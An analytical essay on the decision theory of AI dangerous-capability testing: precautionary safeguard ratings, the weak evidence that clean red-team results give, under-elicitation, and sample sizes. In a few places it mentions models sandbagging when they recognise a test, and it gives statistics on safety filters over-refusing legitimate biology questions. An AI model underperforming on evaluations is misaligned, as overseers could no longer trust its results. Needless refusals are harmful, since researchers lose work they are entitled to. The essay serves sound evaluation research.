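At 1% prevalence, the test reduces the loss by about 80% compared with either blanket policy. At 0.1%, it produces about 100 false alarms and catches 0.9 dangerous models on average, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. At 10%, it spares 810 harmless models from safeguards but misses ten dangerous ones, which adds 1,000 units of loss.

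The range in the last column comes from two comparisons, with *p* for the prevalence and *L* for the loss ratio. Testing is better than safeguarding none if its false alarms cost less than the misses it prevents:

(1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) < *p* × *L* × sensitivity

Testing is better than safeguarding every model if its misses cost less than the false alarms it avoids:

*p* × *L* × (1 − sensitivity) < (1 − *p*) × specificity

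Dividing both inequalities by 1 − *p* turns *p* into the prior odds. Dividing the first by the sensitivity and the second by one minus the sensitivity then leaves the inverse likelihood ratios on the other side. With LR+ for the likelihood ratio of a flag and LR− for that of a clean result, a free test is better than both blanket policies only if

1 / LR+ < prior odds × *L* < 1 / LR−

For the illustrative test, LR+ is 9 and LR− is one ninth, so the prior odds times the loss ratio must lie between one ninth and 9. At 1% prevalence, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so we multiply both limits by 99 and find that the loss ratio must lie between 11 and 891. The upper limit is 81 times the lower limit at every prevalence.

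A test helps only if its result can change the decision. Safeguarding a model is not worthwhile below the lower limit even if the test flags it, and is worthwhile above the upper limit even if the test does not.

The table also suggests that as a capability spreads, the best policy changes from safeguarding no models to testing them, and then to safeguarding all of them. This assumes that the test and the loss ratio of 100 stay the same. A company that stops relying on its test at the last stage isn't necessarily careless or overcautious.

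Testing costs money, which narrows the range. If testing one model costs a twentieth as much as a false alarm, the range at 1% prevalence shrinks from 11–891 to about 17–841. The calculation also leaves out other reasons to test. After putting ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still needed evaluations to rule out the need for the next level of protection.

### When the stakes are too high for the test

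Suppose that a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed detection does 10,000. At 1% prevalence, safeguarding all 1,000 models does 990 units of harm, one for each harmless model. Following the test spares 891 of those harmless models but misses one dangerous model, which brings the total to 10,099 units.

In such a case the developer needs a more sensitive test. At 1% prevalence, raising the sensitivity from 90% to 99% would increase the upper limit from 891 to 8,910, while raising the specificity to 99% instead would increase the limit only to 980. With specificity still at 90%, the test would need a sensitivity of about 99.1% to be worth following at a loss ratio of 10,000. Lowering the cutoff might achieve that sensitivity, but a developer with only a few models to test on could not confirm that it had.

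This doesn't justify safeguards on every piece of software. A small image detector might have a one in a million chance of a dangerous biological capability. Even at a loss ratio of 10,000, its prior odds times the loss ratio would be only 0.01, far below one ninth, so the best policy would be to leave it alone. Safeguarding every model makes sense only for a group of models in which danger is reasonably likely. The loss ratio must also be finite, because an infinite one would justify restricting anything with a probability of danger above zero.

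### The precautionary flags of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having passed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. The relevant threshold was the ability to help people with basic technical training acquire and use weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below that threshold to need only ordinary protections. But it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary, so that it could have them ready before they were required and start finding their faults.

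The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic released it with the new protections while still evaluating whether it needed them, and said it might remove them if the model did not.

The evaluation alone therefore didn't trigger the safeguards. Anthropic had already made much of the decision based on a trend, which amounts to acting on a high prior. Its tests still affected the outcome, since Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary protections.

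Two months later OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its precautionary High rating in biology. OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been very close to the High threshold, so several improvements that each looked minor could together push a model past it.

The evidence was mixed. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models. On ten very hard biology questions where searching the literature helped, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. It also gave wrong details that could set them back by months, and a beginner would still need practical skills.

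OpenAI also quizzed people without a biosafety background on producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. With ChatGPT agent, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on abrin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on anthrax. But the study was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and participants used a version with safeguards, so the results don't show that the underlying model was harmless.

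OpenAI also accepted false alarms at the next stage. It tuned the monitors that check ChatGPT agent's conversations to catch as much dangerous content as possible, even if they blocked some safe uses. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the main monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. In August 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary rating.

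### From flagging models to narrowing filters

By mid-2026 the three largest American developers had safeguards on their leading models whether or not they had firm evidence of danger, which is close to a policy of safeguarding every frontier model. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic applied protections equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI kept its High biology rating for GPT-5.5. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were below its critical level for weapons but added precautionary safeguards to both.

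For the most capable models, the uncertainty is now about how well the filters work rather than whether the model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's assessments of Fable 5 showed that the model could give a malicious actor significant help. The company was less sure how to tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones, so at launch it blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model, Opus 5. In August 2026 a retrained classifier reduced these handovers by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

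Anthropic did something similar for cybersecurity. In its system card for Fable 5.1, published in September, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, and expects to block some harmless uses as a result. It also says the new safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they trigger more often than Opus 5's.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training to make biological or chemical weapons. The company's risk reports must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. But Anthropic no longer commits to every measure it thinks the industry needs. GovAI notes that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards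 in place. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. If that is right, a drastic response to a false alarm would do further harm by giving competitors more influence for no benefit.

Precautions can also be much milder. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A report is far less burdensome than a delayed release, so it is worth writing at a much lower probability of danger.

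Some recent evaluations cannot yet flag or clear a model. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 describes a simulated laboratory in which the model plans experiments and operates instruments over several weeks of work. OpenAI has not yet set an indicative threshold for a worrying result, according to passages quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026).

### Whether precautionary flags are justified

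The best argument for the 2025 flags is based on the prior. If a company's last few models were close to a threshold, it might reasonably give the next one a 30% chance of crossing it. A clean result from the illustrative test would lower that chance only to 4.5%, so safeguards would still be worthwhile at any loss ratio above 21.

This argument is stronger near a threshold, where Anthropic found that it takes longer to determine a model's status. Until it knows, the company has to hold the model back, release it with safeguards, or release it without them. It can remove unnecessary safeguards later, but it may not be able to undo a theft of the weights. Safeguards also improve with use, so the first false alarm gives the company practice that it will need for a later, more dangerous model. *Risky Business*, by the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites OpenAI's precautionary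 rating as a good example for other developers.

Critics can reply that "we could not rule it out" is too easy a standard to meet. The worse a company's tests are, the less it can rule out and the more models it will flag. Once every new model is flagged, people can no longer use the flags to identify unusually dangerous models. A flag may not guarantee much protection either. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of OpenAI's system card, the security standard that accompanies a High rating is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. The 2025 flags may also have come early, since Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that models from the middle of that year often gave novices wrong laboratory advice.

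A more serious objection is that false alarms deny access to researchers, including those working on vaccines and infections. Biology is one of the fields where AI could do the most good, and a false alarm can also lead to deaths if refusals delay a useful treatment. Those deaths would be much harder to trace to a decision than deaths from an attack, so a company may give them too little weight.

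Graded safeguards address much of this objection. When a question triggers Fable 5's classifier, the user still gets an answer, but from Opus 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the realistic alternative to occasional handovers was using the weaker model all the time, not having an unrestricted one. Companies can also exempt people they have vetted, as Anthropic did from the start with ASL-3 and as OpenAI planned for ChatGPT agent.

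Cheaper safeguards raise the loss ratio because they reduce the cost of a false alarm. In the dollar illustration with a 1 in 100 chance of an attack, reducing the cost of safeguards from $20 million to $2 million would raise the ratio from 99 to 999. At 1% prevalence, that is above 891, the upper limit for following the test, so the developer should safeguard every model. This holds only if the cheaper safeguards prevent as much harm. If they prevented a tenth as much, the ratio would be back at 99.

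However, the answer is incomplete for working biologists. Anthropic admits that Fable 5 is not suitable for their work, and a weaker model is a poor substitute when the task needs the stronger one. The case for precaution is therefore strongest when developers measure how many legitimate requests they block and keep reducing that number. Opus 5.5 went from answering 37% of the benign BioTIER prompts to answering 57% within a week while still refusing almost all the risky ones, so many of its earlier refusals were evidently unnecessary.

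Newman and colleagues raise the opposite objection. They want thresholds with a margin of safety, but they also want developers to be prepared to withhold a model entirely. Flagging a model as a precaution and then releasing it is not enough if the safeguards don't work. Even for the four models that refused the most BioTIER prompts, the same topic accounted for 42–45% of the risky prompts that each of them wrongly answered.

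### Is a miss always far more costly?

In screening for the ability to help start a pandemic, a missed detection is probably much worse than a false alarm if the response to an alarm is a set of well-targeted filters. This may not be true for other capabilities or safeguards.

Some dangerous capabilities are also useful for defence. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers to exploit them or defenders to fix them, so restricting it also harms defenders. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect better defences to offset an increase in the number of people able to make weapons of mass destruction, but acknowledged that defensive uses might make stronger safeguards for cybersecurity unnecessary. OpenAI puts biology and chemistry in a single category, but considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones.

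The harm from a missed detection also depends on what other models are available. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 risky BioTIER prompts. If its answers were as good as those of a new closed model, filters on the new model would prevent little harm. The test doesn't show that they were, because it records whether a model gave the requested information, not whether the information was correct or practical. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give attackers capabilities they could not find anywhere else. Missing the first model to cross a threshold is therefore likely to do the most harm, and the harm from a miss falls as freely available models catch up.

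A false alarm also does less harm, for the same reason. The researcher whose question Opus 5.5 refused got good answers from open-weight models for a few dollars. If the losses from false alarms and missed detections fall by a similar proportion, the loss ratio hardly changes, although the decision matters less.

Both kinds of error do more harm when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. If testing misses a dangerous capability, the release cannot be undone. Developers also cannot rely on filters around a model that other people run, so their main safeguard is to withhold the weights, which means a false alarm can deprive researchers and businesses of the whole model.

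Whether a response is worthwhile depends on its cost and on how much harm cheaper measures would prevent. In the dollar illustration with a 1 in 100 chance of an attack, filters prevent $2 billion of expected harm for $20 million, while cancelling the release would prevent the full $2.5 billion. Suppose cancelling costs $1.25 billion in lost revenue and lost benefits to users. Its loss ratio is then only 1, compared with 99 for the filters. Cancelling instead of using the filters would prevent another $500 million of expected harm but cost over $1.2 billion more, so on these invented figures it would be a mistake even if the model were certainly dangerous. If the filters stopped only 20% of misuse instead of 80%, cancelling would prevent $2 billion more than the filters and would be worth the cost.

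## How much a clean result proves

A company that releases a model without extra safeguards usually relies on a clean test result. Evaluators sent the model hundreds of dangerous requests, or set it dozens of difficult tasks, and it never produced what they were looking for. This result is more reassuring the more often a dangerous model would have produced it under the same conditions.

### No harmful answers in 520 prompts

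Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* each time someone sends it a dangerous prompt. (This per-trial rate describes one model, unlike prevalence, which describes a group.) The chance of a harmless answer is 1 − *p* for one prompt and (1 − *p*)² for two independent prompts. For *n* prompts,

Chance of no harmful answers = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this formula to AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of getting through the whole set without giving one. A model that gives them 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance. A run with no harmful answers is therefore weak evidence that a model never gives them.

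To find out what a clean sheet does rule out, evaluators can ask which values of *p* would make it surprising. By convention, that means a chance of 5% or less. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. For 520 prompts it gives 0.58%, while the exact calculation gives 0.57%, or one in 174.

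The 0.57% is an upper limit on the harm rate, with 95% confidence, not the probability that the model is dangerous. The actual rate could be much lower, since a model that never gives harmful answers would get the same limit.

Whether such a limit is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. An attacker whose requests succeed one time in 1,000 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. That is a serious weakness if the attacker wants to break into a computer, because a program can make the attempts and check which one worked. It matters less in a laboratory, where each attempt may take weeks and a novice could not tell which of 1,000 sets of instructions was correct.

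### The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet

Kaur also worked out how far a clean sheet should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities: that the model has a certain harm rate, or that it has half that rate, because safety reports most often claim a reduction of 50%. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean sheet at the higher rate divided by the chance at the lower one:

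Likelihood ratio = ((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

A clean result on 520 prompts is good evidence about common harms but almost worthless for rare ones. Suppose the true rate of harm is either 0.1% or 0.05%. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. If the two possible rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

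A single harmful answer can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean result, depending on the rates being compared. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer in 520 is the stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54 in favor of the higher rate. If the lower rate stays at half the higher one, a clean result becomes stronger once the higher rate exceeds about 0.13%. Kaur uses this comparison to defend benchmarks against people who call them worthless, but it is easy to misread, because above 0.27% one harmful answer is also evidence for the lower rate. At a 1% rate, evaluators should expect about five harmful answers, so seeing only one suggests that the rate is lower.

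Distinguishing a rate from half that rate also takes many prompts. If the alternative is a model that never gives harmful answers, the likelihood ratio is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or 0.59 for a rate of one in a thousand. Evaluators then need only about half as many prompts for equally strong evidence.

### How many prompts are enough

The likelihood ratio formula also gives the number of prompts needed. Let τ be the likelihood ratio that evaluators want a clean sheet to reach, and *r* the lower rate as a fraction of the higher one. Then

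*n* ≈ ln(1 / τ) / (*p* × (1 − *r*))

The next table gives Kaur's exact results for *r* = 0.5 and the number of prompts that keeps the chance of a misleading clean result below 5%.

| Prompts needed, all with harmless answers | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Halve the odds of the higher rate** (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| **Keep misleading clean sheets below 5%** | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
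| **Cut the odds tenfold** (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| **Cut the odds a hundredfold** (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur examined eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. Seven have at least the 299 prompts required at a 1% harm rate, but none has the 2,995 required at 0.1%.

If evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, they cannot meet even the weakest standard in the table when the harm rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. This boundary comes from solving the formula for *p*. Kaur recommends that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks below the boundary and look for other kinds of evidence. The 100,000 limit is an assumption about budgets, and a budget ten times larger would make the boundary ten times lower. Nobody has measured the true rates of weapons-related harms well enough to know whether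 they are above or below the boundary.

Evaluators can also reduce the number of prompts they need by scoring partial help as harmful, which raises the rate they are trying to detect. A clean result then also supports a stronger claim, because the model has not given even partial help.

The required strength of evidence comes from the loss ratio, *L*, and the prior. By the same cost rule that sets the best cutoff, releasing a model without extra safeguards makes sense only if the clean sheet brings the odds that it is dangerous down to 1 / *L* or less. The clean sheet therefore needs a likelihood ratio of at most

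τ = 1 / (*L* × prior odds)

With even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100, τ is 0.01, and the bottom row of the table applies. A company worried about a harm rate of 0.1% would then need 9,204 prompts. With the 1% prior used earlier and a loss ratio of 1,000, it would need about 4,600.

Substituting τ into the sample-size formula shows that the number of prompts required grows only with the logarithm of the loss ratio. With even prior odds and a harm rate of 0.1%, raising the loss ratio from 100 to 1,000 increases the requirement from 9,204 prompts to about 13,800. Keeping the ratio at 100 but testing for a harm that is ten times rarer increases it to 92,097. Somewhat more testing can therefore often resolve a disagreement about the loss ratio, but a disagreement about which harm rate matters can require an impractical number of prompts.

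Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting a limit for one. Kaur simulated comparisons between models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance of detecting the difference, known as statistical power, was 23%. Raising it to 80% would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. A developer that used AdvBench to check whether a new model was worse than the old one would miss an increase from 0.5% to 1% about three times in four, so a finding of "no significant increase" could simply reflect too few prompts.

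### Prompts that resemble each other

All these figures assume independent prompts, but benchmarks often contain many prompts reworded from a few templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The earlier correction for related models also works for families of related prompts.

For families of 25 prompts with a correlation of only 0.1, the correction divides the number of prompts by 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur cautions that using the reduced number is an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the correlation for the final figure.

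Companies do not always report what they counted. For Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. Four prompts produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal, but the report does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can estimate how many prompts sometimes produce a harmful response but not how often a user would receive one.

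A clean result also covers only the kind of prompt that evaluators tried. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The user queries were mostly ordinary, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers type. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when success on some tasks can guarantee anything about a whole family of them. The number of tests needed for a guarantee across several environments at once depends on a measure of how much the environments differ.

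### From harm rates to capabilities

A harm rate depends on both a model's capabilities and how often it refuses. A model could be capable of explaining exactly how to make a nerve agent and still refuse all 520 requests. That result would be evidence that its safeguards work, at least against those prompts, but would give no information about the capability. Capability evaluators therefore prefer a version of the model that almost never refuses.

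The zero-event formula still applies to a capability if *p* is the rate at which a capable model would succeed at the task. This rate can be far higher than the harm rates that worry Kaur. If a capable model would succeed in 30% of attempts, it has less than a 3% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten straight failures are strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. If it would succeed only once in 30 attempts, evaluators need 89 straight failures to meet the same 5% standard that requires 2,995 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. The pessimistic half of Kaur's argument applies only to capabilities that a model shows very rarely.

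Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to any way of testing a model, including a campaign in which experts adapt their approach as they go. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one campaign succeeds if the model is dangerous, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds if the model is not. After *n* independent campaigns without a success,

Likelihood ratio = ((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))ⁿ

For a whole campaign, *q*₁ is the sensitivity and *q*₀ the false alarm rate. If these are 90% and 10%, as in the invented evaluation from earlier sections, one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of one ninth. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of harmless models, a failure has a ratio of two thirds, which is much weaker evidence. Companies that report how often an attack works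 are giving *q*₁ without *q*₀, but both are needed to weigh a failure.

In this formula, *n* is the number of campaigns. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has completed one trial. A second trial would require a different expert to start again without knowing what the first had tried.

Successes and failures also differ more in how much they prove when testing for a capability than when measuring a harm rate. One working attack that other testers can reproduce shows that a model can build it, while many failures show only that the model cannot do so often under those conditions.

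### Testing for absence

Evaluators who find nothing can truthfully report that they saw no evidence of a capability, even if they barely looked. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, reverse the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold. Evaluators may conclude that the rate is lower only if a model at the threshold would be unlikely to produce as few successes as they observed. The test is one-sided because only a low number of successes counts against the assumption.

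The table shows three such tests for a threshold rate of 1%. Each has at most a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 1%.

| Illustration: attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| **299** | 0 | 74% |
| **473** | 1 | 92% |
| **628** | 2 | 97% |

The last column is the power of the test. A single success in 299 attempts prevents a clean result, so about a quarter of models at a tenth of the threshold rate would fail the test. A developer that wants to clear safe models reliably has to run more attempts.

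Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reduce the number of attempts needed with sequential testing, in which evaluators update the likelihood ratio after every attempt and stop once the evidence is strong enough either way. In the example, 326 failures in a row would clear the model with a 5% error rate in each direction, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates would need 628 attempts. When the capability is absent, sequential testing takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average. Evaluators have to set the stopping rule beforehand, because if they run an ordinary test and stop whenever the results look good, they will clear too many models.

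Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative results came from too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. For example, ChatGPT agent failed at a simulated network attack in all 16 trials, which rules out only success rates above 17%.

### When the test setup is too weak

A capable model can also fail a test because evaluators don't draw out its ability, a problem called under-elicitation. Common causes are missing tools, poor instructions, too little time, and too few attempts.

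*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time. With better supporting software, the same model succeeded 71% of the time on its first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. As a measure of the model's ability, the 5% was badly wrong, and a narrow margin of error would have made it look more reliable.

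Results also depend heavily on how much computing power evaluators allow. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), varied the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that models could use for each task. Models solved about 8% of the institute's narrower cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

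The study also estimated the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that the best models complete with an 80% success rate. It was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones did. A budget that was adequate for last year's model can therefore be too small to show much of what this year's model can do, and a developer that keeps the test unchanged to allow comparison may not notice that it has become less sensitive.

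More computing power does not always raise a model's score. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing power is most useful when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind the study, adds that feedback and repeated attempts help by different amounts on different tests. It recommends reporting scores across a range of budgets. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, a low score is weak evidence of what the model could do with more.

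In biology, evaluators have sometimes given people better tools than the models they were compared with. The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a test in which AI models did much worse than PhD-level researchers at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Only the researchers could use tools, so a model with web search might have done a lot better.

Running more trials doesn't solve this problem, because every trial has the same weakness. In an invented example, there is an 80% chance that the setup is good enough to bring out a capability. If it is, a capable model succeeds in 5% of attempts. If it isn't, the model never succeeds. The chance that a capable model fails every time is then

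0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ

The chance that a model with the capability produces a clean result is 68% after ten attempts, 20.5% after 100, and 20% after a million. If models without the capability always fail, the likelihood ratio of a clean result can never fall below 0.2. An evaluator who overlooked the chance that the setup can't elicit the capability would calculate a ratio of 0.006 after 100 attempts and be far too confident. After the first 100 attempts, the money would be better spent on a different setup.

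### Checking the test on a model known to be dangerous

A test can produce zero successes because the model is harmless or because the test is bad. Laboratories deal with this by running a positive control, a sample known to contain what they are looking for. If the test misses it, they discard the negative results. The AI equivalent is a model known to have the capability. The share of test campaigns that detect the capability in that model is an estimate of the test's sensitivity.

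The next table shows why evaluators need that figure. In every row, the false alarm rate is 10% and the model has received a clean result.

| Illustration: sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability of danger, from a 30% prior | From a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| **99%** | 0.011 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| **90%** | 0.11 | 4.5% | 0.11% |
| **50%** | 0.56 | 19% | 0.56% |
| **10%** | 1 | 30% | 1% |

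In the last row, the test flags dangerous and harmless models equally often, so a clean result doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous. Readers can't tell this from the clean result alone. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build reference models with known capabilities, but almost none report how often their tests detect those models.

A test that reliably detects a very capable positive control may still miss a model just above the threshold. The best control is therefore a model only slightly above the threshold, and evaluators should test it with the same tools, budget and number of attempts as the new model. The new model may also underperform when it recognises a test, in which case sensitivity measured on a control that does not underperform will overstate the test's chance of detecting the new model.

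An earlier theoretical paper examined how the chance of detection grows as models pass a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place every danger on a single scale and assign a detection rate to the tests at each level. Evaluators take the most dangerous ability they detect as their estimate of the model's level. If the detection rate is a constant *k*, the chance of missing a model that has passed the threshold by a distance *d* is

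*e* to the power −*k* × *d*

The formula has the same form as the zero-event formula, since (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. In both cases, each additional chance of detection cuts the remaining probability of a miss by the same proportion.

The paper uses an invented danger scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. If the detection rate is modest at every level, the chance that evaluators miss the crossing of the threshold altogether is just under 10%. The chance rises to about 40% if they have few tests for dangers beyond level 6, and to more than 80% if the threshold lies where tests are scarce. These results support dividing money between tests of abilities that current models nearly have and tests of more severe ones, so that evaluators can see danger approaching and recognise it once it arrives.

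These percentages depend on strong assumptions. The model rules out false alarms by assuming that an AI system never passes a test more demanding than its true level. It also places all capabilities on one scale, although a real system may be excellent at hacking and poor at biology. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that detection rates are difficult to estimate from real evaluations. Their model is useful for seeing where gaps in testing do most harm, but not for determining the sensitivity of an actual test.

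### What companies conclude from clean results

Critics say that companies often claim more than their tests support. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found that published reports on AI models frequently leave out basic details of how evaluators ran a test and used the results to judge risk. Readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's abilities, the way evaluators elicited them, or safeguards active during the test. The researchers propose a reporting standard under which companies would state what result would rule a capability in or out, how they elicited the capability, how many times they ran the test, and how uncertain the result is.

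Kaur's preliminary review of nine public reports found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the nine reports gave enough information to correct for related prompts. A company already has this information when it finishes a test, so it could publish it with little effort, though some details could help an attacker.

Better reporting would not settle whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers this unclear because the evaluations generally test one tool at a time, although a real project might combine several AI systems, and because studies of actual weapons development are rare, expensive and legally difficult.

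Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because someone may always find a better way to use it. They are right that evaluations can't prove an upper bound, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs the probability that it has a dangerous capability, and the model's repeated failure in a good test lowers that probability. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that evaluations could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model if evaluators were better than attackers at drawing out its abilities. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further on dangerous tasks. They lose most of these if the weights are published or stolen, and few evaluators could match a government's resources.

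A dispute about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a company can reach a reasonable conclusion from poor evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

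METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey could not support this conclusion. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so the risk could be substantial even if everyone chose it. Five employees initially gave a different answer, and when Anthropic contacted them to clarify, one never answered the question directly. The survey also told employees that it would help rule the capability in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged lower estimates.

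METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of any credible report, after months of use, that the model had automated a risky field of science. The company's conclusion can therefore be right even if the critics are also right that its argument was weak.

Another METR assessment, its 2025 test of OpenAI's GPT-5, shows how additional checks can strengthen a clean result. A review of the model's written reasoning suggested that it was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that the measured abilities were not misleading. These checks address the test's sensitivity, which more trials could not have done.

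Tests of graded difficulty provide more information than a row of failures because they show how far a model is from the threshold. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half of the software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. Even the top of that range is far short of the weeks or months a research project takes, and METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. However, the range does not account for every source of error. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget alone increased the estimated task length sevenfold.

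Months of public use without a serious incident helped persuade METR that Opus 4.6 was safe, but Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model.

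## The 2025 biology alarm tested in the laboratory

Researchers can check the precautionary flags placed on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent in 2025 against a laboratory experiment, a check that is rarely possible for a dangerous capability. That summer, 153 novices attempted virology procedures in a real laboratory, about half with leading AI models and the rest with only the internet.

### Better than virologists on paper

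One reason for concern was a result on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Most thought an AI model would first match a top team of virologists on the test after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. The median expert saw a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, rising to 1.5% if a model matched such a team.

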